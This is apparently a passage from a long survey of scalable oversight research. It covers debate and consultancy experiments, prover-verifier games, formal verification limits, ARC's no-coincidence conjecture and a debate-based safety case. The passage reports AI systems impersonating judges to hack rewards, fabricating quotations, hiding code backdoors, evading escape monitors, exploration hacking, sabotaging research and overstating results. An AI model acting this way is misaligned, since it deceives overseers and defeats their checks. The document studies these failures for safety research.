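That count means little without a baseline. One baseline is the judge's accuracy before hearing any argument, and another is its accuracy under "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for one answer. Researchers often assign the advisor's side at random, so a judge who always agrees with the advisor scores 50%. In "open consultancy", the advisor argues for the answer it prefers. This baseline is harder to beat, because a judge who always agrees is then as accurate as the advisor.

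### Stories that the judge could not read

The early studies used reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns, and the debates did not make human judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges who could not read the story were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read it. Akbir Khan and colleagues then had language models argue in a similar setting, with people and weaker models as judges. The judges' accuracy rose with the persuasiveness of the debaters but fell with that of the consultants.

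These judges were weak only because they had not seen the text. A quotation from the story works like a small certificate, and the right one may be all the judge needs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could see in full. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

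### People questioning a model

The simplest way to check a model is to ask it questions. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did much better than the model alone, and much better than they did unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

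Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on subjects people knew little about: law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions with the help of an OpenAI model that was right on exactly three of them. People scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model, but the model scored 75%.

The participants caught some of the model's errors. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, and in 40 of those cases they had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model favoured the right answer during the conversation. But the participants' overall accuracy was 71%, so they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost more correct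 answers by doubting it than they gained.

Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This group did better when the model was wrong, but its overall advantage (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant. In a second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

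Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people make good decisions mainly when people can use them to check the answer. The results of Recchia and colleagues fit this view without testing it directly. When a model explains a rule of evidence law, a layperson may find reasons to agree but can't use the explanation to confirm that the rule exists. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, the team usually did worse than the AI. Overseers might accept that loss if the errors they caught were the dangerous ones, but none of these studies measured how harmful the errors were.

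### People judging debates

A second model that argues the other side gives people objections they might not think of. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, who judged factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single GPT-4o consultant.

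The consultancy sessions also show how easily one fluent advisor can mislead people. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. The judge still gave the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Roughly half the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, and each spoke three times in at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

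This is the best recent evidence that debate helps people, but the effect is less certain than the 16-point rise makes it seem. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only nine points, and with 507 people split across five conditions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Among people who had heard a debate, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but these were just over a quarter of the judgments. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method in the study. Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy.

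### Weaker models as judges

Training can require millions of judgements, so developers often use a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to such models too. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, slightly below chance. The larger judges could already answer most of the questions, so they are a poor substitute for a judge that can't.

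Panels of model judges did not solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The starting score was low because the researchers had instructed some copies to hold false beliefs. In panels of identical models that did not have to reach consensus, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

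Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps a weak judge. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the whole problem. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

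| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by proposer / judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

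The critic helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, accuracy improved mostly because the judge recognized more of the wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the mistake that matters most in training, because rewarding a model for wrong answers teaches it to produce more of them. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points.

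The same experiment measured the gap between producing and checking. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged proposed solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. A checker that accepted every solution would be right about as often as the models solved the problems, so the difference is a fair measure of what checking adds. It supports the claim that checking is easier than producing for a given model. But the gap appeared in all five pairings, including the two in which the critic didn't help the judge, so it does not guarantee that a weaker judge will benefit from a critic.

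Two other conditions matched the results better. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. Without a critic, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's assessment. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could measure both conditions before relying on a judge.

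A single criticism produced the whole gain. Adding rebuttals left the judges' verdicts unchanged at least 94% of the time. In the theory of debate, the exchange narrows a large claim down to one small step, but on these tasks the judge could already test the critic's first objection, for example by working through an input on which the program fails.

The weakest judges may do better when their advisors cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisors, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. But two advisors with the same blind spot can sincerely agree on a wrong answer, leaving the judge with no objection to consider.

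### Wider gaps

Most of these judges were only a little weaker than the models they judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked what happens as the gap grows. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven.

The researchers had many pairs of models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In the debate game, a judge listens to two models argue about a factual question. In the backdoor game, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the code. In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens. They fitted a curve to each side's results to show how skill at the game depended on a model's general rating on a public leaderboard.

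They then used the curves to estimate the success of a chain like Carlson's, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. Every link has to hold. Three checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, and with the best number of links, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
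| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. Even the rate for debate is far below the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite the United States' requirement that aircraft cause fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

These percentages are rough because they depend on the shape of the fitted curves and because the leaderboard partly measures which style of answer people like. The games are also simplified. Stronger models won the backdoor game more often because more of their malicious programs worked, not because they hid the malicious part better, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The debate figure assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. The ranking of the games is more informative than the exact numbers. In debate, greater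 skill helped the judge win more often but barely helped the debater trying to mislead it.

### Training against a weak judge

Judging is harder when a model trains against the judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied it on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote solutions, and the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the final answers were right without seeing the true answers. The judge's verdicts were the solver's main reward.

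Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The impersonation did not develop. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain over training without a critic is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability is important for tasks without known answers, because developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

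In early runs, the critic won nearly every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevents it from fully explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a debate without such restrictions will usually end with one side fooling the judge. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

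In a side experiment, the researchers trained a critic on the true answers and rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. This critic improved very slowly, although a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. The model could therefore learn which solutions were correct, and persuading the judge was the harder part. This bears directly on the theorems, which assume that an honest debater who knows where the error is can make the judge see it.

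### Systems trained to be checkable

Developers can also train the stronger model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting school mathematics problems right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

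The researchers then set up a game with a much smaller verifier, typically trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that do.
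3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions added.

By the end of training, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original's. It solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a developer might avoid some of this gap by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to write up the solution.

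Completeness and soundness have weaker meanings in the game than in the theorems. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover could be any function, a stable outcome of the game would have both properties exactly. Real networks can't represent every function, and training may not reach a stable outcome. In practice, soundness meant that a few kinds of attack had failed. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, every attack failed from the second round on, but each attacker had only 8,000 training steps. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

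In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They prove that a stable outcome of their game is an interactive proof if both sides are scored on the input where the verifier does worst. In training, they minimise the average error instead, because a finite set of examples may not include that input.

The researchers tested the idea on competition programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The best two protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain came from a weak baseline, since a better training method later made the lone verifier much more accurate too. To estimate the worst case, they ran each test ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong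 every time. Most protocols lowered that number, but none brought it to zero, which a theorem about every input would require. They warn readers not to treat the method as a guarantee of safety.

Noga Amit and colleagues avoid this weakness with what they call self-proving models. They train only the prover and use a hand-written verifier. Suppose a model has to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It answers 6 and adds the numbers −1 and 3 as a certificate. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. Training affects only how often the model produces a right answer with a valid certificate, and cannot make the verifier accept a wrong one.

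| Method | Verifier | Rejects false answers | Accepts true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier games | Small trained network | On average, against the attacks tried | On average |
| Neural interactive proofs | Trained network | For every input in the theorem, on average in the experiments | The same |
| Self-proving models | Fixed algorithm | For every input | On average |

Self-proving models keep the full strength of an interactive proof, but someone has to write the verifier. People usually train a verifier because they don't know how to write one.

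### Work without an answer key

All these experiments on judges and trained verifiers depend on an answer key, so they cover only questions that somebody could already settle. The researchers made the judges weak by hiding a story from them, choosing a smaller model, recruiting non-experts or allowing only 45 seconds. A superhuman AI would know things that no expert could put in a key. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, so a person judging a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. They also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training for reward soon overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test, since a system with its own hidden aim might not lose that aim so easily.

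Research is a better test, because nobody has the answers in advance. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that models' write-ups of their own experiments overstated the results, so someone who read only the write-ups would have overrated the work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge whole papers. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

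The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas similar to the human authors' ideas. But they tested the ideas on small datasets they picked by hand or generated, then presented weak negative results as real findings. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

AI reviewers had also assessed the agents' drafts dozens of times. They never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. In this case, AI systems could recognise bad research before they could produce good research, as Christiano would expect.

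The human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were bad enough that this made little difference. The reviewers were unusually strong judges because they had each spent months on the same question. The study doesn't show whether a less expert reader would have rejected the papers, or whether these experts would have noticed the flaw in a paper that was wrong but well made.

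## Whether an AI system can be checked, and not only its answers

The expert reviewers could reject the agents' papers before anyone relied on them. When an AI sends messages, changes code or runs laboratory equipment, its actions take effect before users can review them, so users need to know in advance how it will behave. Some researchers think nobody can establish this for a superintelligent system.

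### Rice's theorem

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that ensuring a superintelligent system never does harm is mathematically impossible. Their argument rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It says that no method can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. (The exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.)

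*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains why no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. Suppose such a checker existed. Take a harmless program Q and write a new program that runs Q and does something harmful as soon as Q finishes. The new program does harm exactly when Q finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence might run any program in the course of its work, so guaranteeing its safety would mean handling every program.

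CSER replies that people only need to verify the program they intend to run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, even though Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER claims only that computability theory doesn't rule out predicting a complex AI, not that such an AI will be predictable in practice.

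The theorem matters even less for a neural network that answers a single prompt. The network performs a fixed number of steps and stops, and the number of possible prompts is finite, so in principle someone could try them all. But if a prompt can contain 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, and trying them all would take too long, which was also the problem with the billion-page proof.

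### One bad input

The claim that a network never does harm covers every possible prompt, so one harmful response refutes it. The prompt that causes the response is a certificate that the network is unsafe, because anyone can run the network on it and check the result. No one knows of a type of short certificate that could prove safety for every safe network. If one existed, even just for simple networks and a precise definition of "harmful", NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

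A sum-check could in principle confirm that no prompt leads to a forbidden output. But in the worst case, an honest prover using known methods would need about as long as trying all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts would take, so a safe system might be unable to prove that it is safe.

Worst cases don't prevent people from verifying particular networks. Suppose a tiny network sets a drug dose from two sensor readings, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It computes a = x + y − 1 and b = x − y, replaces any negative result with 0, and gives 2a + b millilitres. The manufacturer claims the dose never exceeds 2.5.

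A verification tool can check this by working with ranges instead of single readings. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so the dose is at most 3, which isn't low enough to prove the claim. The tool then splits the problem. If y is at most 0.5, then a is at most 0.5 and the dose is at most 2. If y is at least 0.5, then b is at most 0.5 and the dose is at most 2.5. Every possible reading falls into one of these cases, so the claim is true. In a larger network, the tool may have to keep splitting, and the number of cases can double with each split.

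In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more refined method on networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units. One property they checked was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. More recently, entrants in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition have applied their tools to image classifiers with up to about 140 million weights. They usually check whether the network's label for one particular picture stays the same when the picture is slightly altered.

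Even a small language model with seven billion weights is 50 times larger than this network. The property is also much narrower than safety, because it covers only small changes to one picture. A proof that the network recognises a certain photograph of a dog despite such changes does not show that it recognises a different photograph. To prove that it recognises every dog, someone would first need a formal definition of a picture of a dog.

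### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, hopes for certificates that provide strong evidence of safety, but not proof. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation.

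The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length and never gives two inputs the same output. A circuit that works on 30 bits has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is below 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

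Some circuits never turn an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten zeros. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ones, and this short explanation covers all million inputs. The conjecture says that every circuit with this surprising property has a short certificate that a fast verifier can check. The verifier must accept at least one certificate for every such circuit, but none for 99% of random circuits. If the verifier had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Allowing some mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker and more plausible.

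The same idea applies to AI when "ends in ten zeros" is replaced with "is harmful". If a network never produces a harmful output despite an enormous number of chances to, some structure inside it would explain why. The certificate would describe this structure to a computer. The Alignment Research Center does not expect people to understand it, because the Center thinks it is unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be comprehensible. If the plan worked, people could have good evidence about how certain systems behave even if Yampolskiy is right that no person will ever understand them.

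The evidence would be weaker than a proof, though. In one of the center's examples, a circuit leaves the first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other 20. Such a circuit would be expected to have one kind of bad case on average, and the chance that it has none is about 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits that have none. If the unchanged bits are the only structure it can find, it will also accept the other 63%, which do have bad cases. The conjecture allows these mistakes because such circuits are rare among random ones. But AI systems aren't picked at random, and someone who wanted to fool the verifier could deliberately build a network that it wrongly accepts.

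Scott Aaronson doubts that the conjecture is true. He suspects that networks with such a surprising property will often have it for reasons too complicated to summarise. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) brings the question closer to AI by replacing the circuits with very wide neural networks whose weights are random. For the property to count as a coincidence, these networks must give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson show that this requires the function each unit applies to its input to average zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, a common choice, meets this condition, but ReLU, another common choice, meets it only after a shift.

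In their version, the surprising property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. They say they are agnostic about whether such networks always have short certificates. The printed conjecture needs a correction because it gives the network only n input bits. With n = 20, there are about a million inputs, and each has about a one in a million chance of making all 20 outputs negative. Around 37% of random networks would have the property by chance, and no verifier can accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. With 2n input bits, as Aaronson has described the problem elsewhere, the property is extremely rare.

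*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the original conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Neither result settles whether the conjecture is true.

### Estimating harm that no test has found

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the center reorganised its work in 2025 around the more concrete goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Suppose a network does harm only when 40 internal units switch on together, and each is on for half of all inputs. If the units are independent, this happens for one input in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A million test runs would almost certainly find no harm, but someone who can see the units can calculate its probability by multiplying the units' individual probabilities.

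The calculation depends on the units being independent. If ten of them copy others, only 30 are independent, and the true rate is about one in a billion, a thousand times higher. A million tests would probably still find no case. The method therefore works only if someone identifies the copying. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record structure like this as training adds it to the network, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

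The center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights better than random sampling does. It calculates how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that such calculations miss. According to the same account, the researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate.

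Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can carry hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. A certificate might still exist, but an inspector who receives only the finished weights may have no practical way to find it. The plan therefore requires watching the whole of training. The same difficulty gives a system's builder a great advantage over anyone who checks it later.

### Verifying what a model has learned

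A more modest claim is that a model is accurate on average. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, has applied them to this claim. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a customer can check a model with less data than it took to train.

The model's error rate is easy to estimate from a random sample of cases. It is harder to know whether a much lower rate is possible. Suppose a bank buys a rule that approves everyone whose credit score is above a certain cut-off, and the rule misjudges 15% of applicants. Another cut-off might do far better, or the scores might be so uninformative that 15% is close to the best possible.

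The seller can settle this with a certificate stating that 10% of all applicants have scores below 0.4 but repay their loans, and another 10% have scores above 0.6 but default. A cut-off of 0.6 or lower approves everyone in the second group, and a higher one refuses everyone in the first, so every cut-off is wrong about at least 10% of applicants. The bank can confirm both percentages with a modest random sample, without searching for a better rule.

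The saving grows if the bank uses a separate cut-off in each of d districts. The number of examples needed to learn the cut-offs grows in proportion to d, but the number needed to check that the error is at most about twice the best possible grows roughly as the square root of d, which is 100 for 10,000 districts. The verifier needs less data because it tests whether the overall pattern of errors matches the seller's description, instead of measuring each district separately. The guarantee holds even if a dishonest seller has unlimited computing power.

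Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a task where the prover can ask for the right answer to any input it chooses, but the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier gives the prover a list of inputs to look up and hides among them some whose answers it already knows, so a prover who lies risks being caught. But they also prove that for another family of models, verifying takes about as much data as learning.

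They suggest that a similar proof could show, before anyone switches on an AI, that its behaviour fits human preferences. Nobody would need to write those preferences down, because large numbers of people would instead rate hypothetical actions in questionnaires. The prover would then have to show that the AI's policy scores almost as well as any available alternative.

This gets around the lack of a formula, but it changes the claim. The best available policy may still be bad, and people may rate an action highly because they don't foresee its effects. The guarantee also applies to an average, so the verifier's sample would almost certainly miss a disaster that occurs in one case in a million, just as Carlson's random tests would.

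### Proofs from the builder

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a stricter rule that nobody should run a powerful AI system unless its builder supplies a proof that it meets a safety specification. Programmers have used this arrangement, called "proof-carrying code", since the 1990s. The checker only has to reject every program that arrives without a valid proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe.

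Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an AI could extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program and prove that the program meets its specification. A small proof checker such as Lean's kernel would then verify the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a broader, three-part version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof of safety, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines. No developer has yet released a general-purpose AI with such a guarantee.

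AI has made it easier to write long proofs, which used to look like the main difficulty. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification took a team of specialists years and about 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of program. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs many times longer. But a faster prover does little good if nobody can state what it should prove, and the world model and specification needed for that have not become easier to write at the same pace.

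In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson focused on the world model, arguing that a proof is about symbols and so applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For example, to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make anything that harms people, one would need a model of what any DNA sequence could do in a human body, and nobody has one. Yudkowsky has a closely related worry about plans that act on a world people only partly understand.

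Even verified software depends on such a model. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let an attacker work out secret data from small differences in timing. The proofs about seL4 were still correct, but they did not cover how long operations take, so they did not rule out these attacks.

Dickson also pointed out that a proof about a physical machine is harder for others to check than a proof about a program. Anyone with a computer can recheck a proof about a program, but a proof about a machine assumes that the parts are where the plans show them and that nobody has tampered with them, so someone has to keep inspecting the machine.

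These objections are strongest against very broad guarantees. An engineer doesn't need a model of the human body to prove that the DNA machine's software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That proof would be useful, and it would hold no matter how clever the customer was, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a new pathogen designed by a superhuman AI.

### A formula for "nice"

Aaronson spent time at OpenAI from 2022 studying whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could help a weak verifier get the truth from a powerful AI. But he recognised that the theorems require the claim to be stated mathematically. Nobody knows how to formalise "this AI will be nice and do what I want", and he suggested that formalising it might be 90% of the problem. He still hopes complexity theory can help.

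Goldwasser and colleagues retell an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that shows why the obvious specifications fail. An AI told to find a cure for cancer gives tumours to millions of people so that it can run more experiments, and it finds the cure. A proof that the system would "find a cure for cancer" would have been valid. Adding "without giving anyone cancer" to the specification rules out this plan but not other harmful ones.

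The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that such stories assume a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to understand an instruction. Goldwasser and colleagues grant some tension here, but answer that an AI with a patchy understanding of people could still do considerable harm. The objection also matters less for verification than for predicting disasters. Even if an AI understands perfectly what people mean, a verifier can't confirm this without some way to compare the AI's behaviour with what they mean.

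The Alignment Research Center has the same gap in its plan. Its methods need a well-defined function that scores a system's outputs, and according to the account of its research, this is the most neglected part of the agenda. One option is to let a user's future self judge hard questions. The AI could then score well either by making the world better or by persuading the user that it had, and nobody at the center has solved the technical problem of telling these apart.

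Some partial specifications are easy to write. "This program never opens a network connection" is precise, and engineers can make it true by running the program on a computer without one. A developer may be able to limit what a bad system could do in this way, even without being able to describe good behavior.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that combines limits of this kind with human judgement, so it doesn't need a formula for "nice".

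They imagine an AI that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for about 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that the AI sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. To prevent this, developers train the AI through debate and keep training it while it is in use. Before anyone relies on a paper, a separately trained checker debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time.

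The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible | Rewards have levelled off, and no better strategy remains untried | The system may avoid strategies it doesn't want training to reinforce |
| A system that plays this well is wrong in only a small fraction of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and trials with human judges | Judges may share the same biases, and some true arguments aren't stable |
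| The error rate stays low in use | Training continues on every answer and action | Updates may come too late |
| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Isolation, resets and repeated checks | Errors may be coordinated, or too subtle for debate to expose |

The gap in the first row is called exploration hacking. Training reinforces high-reward behavior only if the system tries it. A debater that never makes a certain good objection will never learn to make it, and its rewards may level off as if nothing better existed. Developers therefore need evidence that the system hasn't held anything back, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to get this reliably. In a version of the paper for an online forum, UK AISI adds that it strongly expects this to require new techniques for examining the inside of a model.

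Another weakness in the second row is that a debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Each part could then look correct to the person who judges it, even though the whole argument fails. Some debate rules let the opponent expose this by cross-examination, but the prover-estimator version that Buhl and colleagues had in mind does not.

The fourth claim depends on how many errors it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the agent performs 10,000 actions in a run and, on average, at most 0.1% of them, or ten, are bad. If sabotage needs 50 bad actions, and errors occur independently, the chance of that many in one run is negligible. But a scheming system could concentrate its errors, with 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, and still average ten per run. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by resetting the system and continuing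 its training, so that it has little chance to coordinate over time.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails for high-stakes uses, where one bad action is enough to cause serious harm, and that these uses probably include the most dangerous superhuman systems. They also say that current techniques are not good enough to make the argument strong even when the stakes are low. The argument is still useful because it breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and shows which of them lack evidence.

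### When safety depends on weakness

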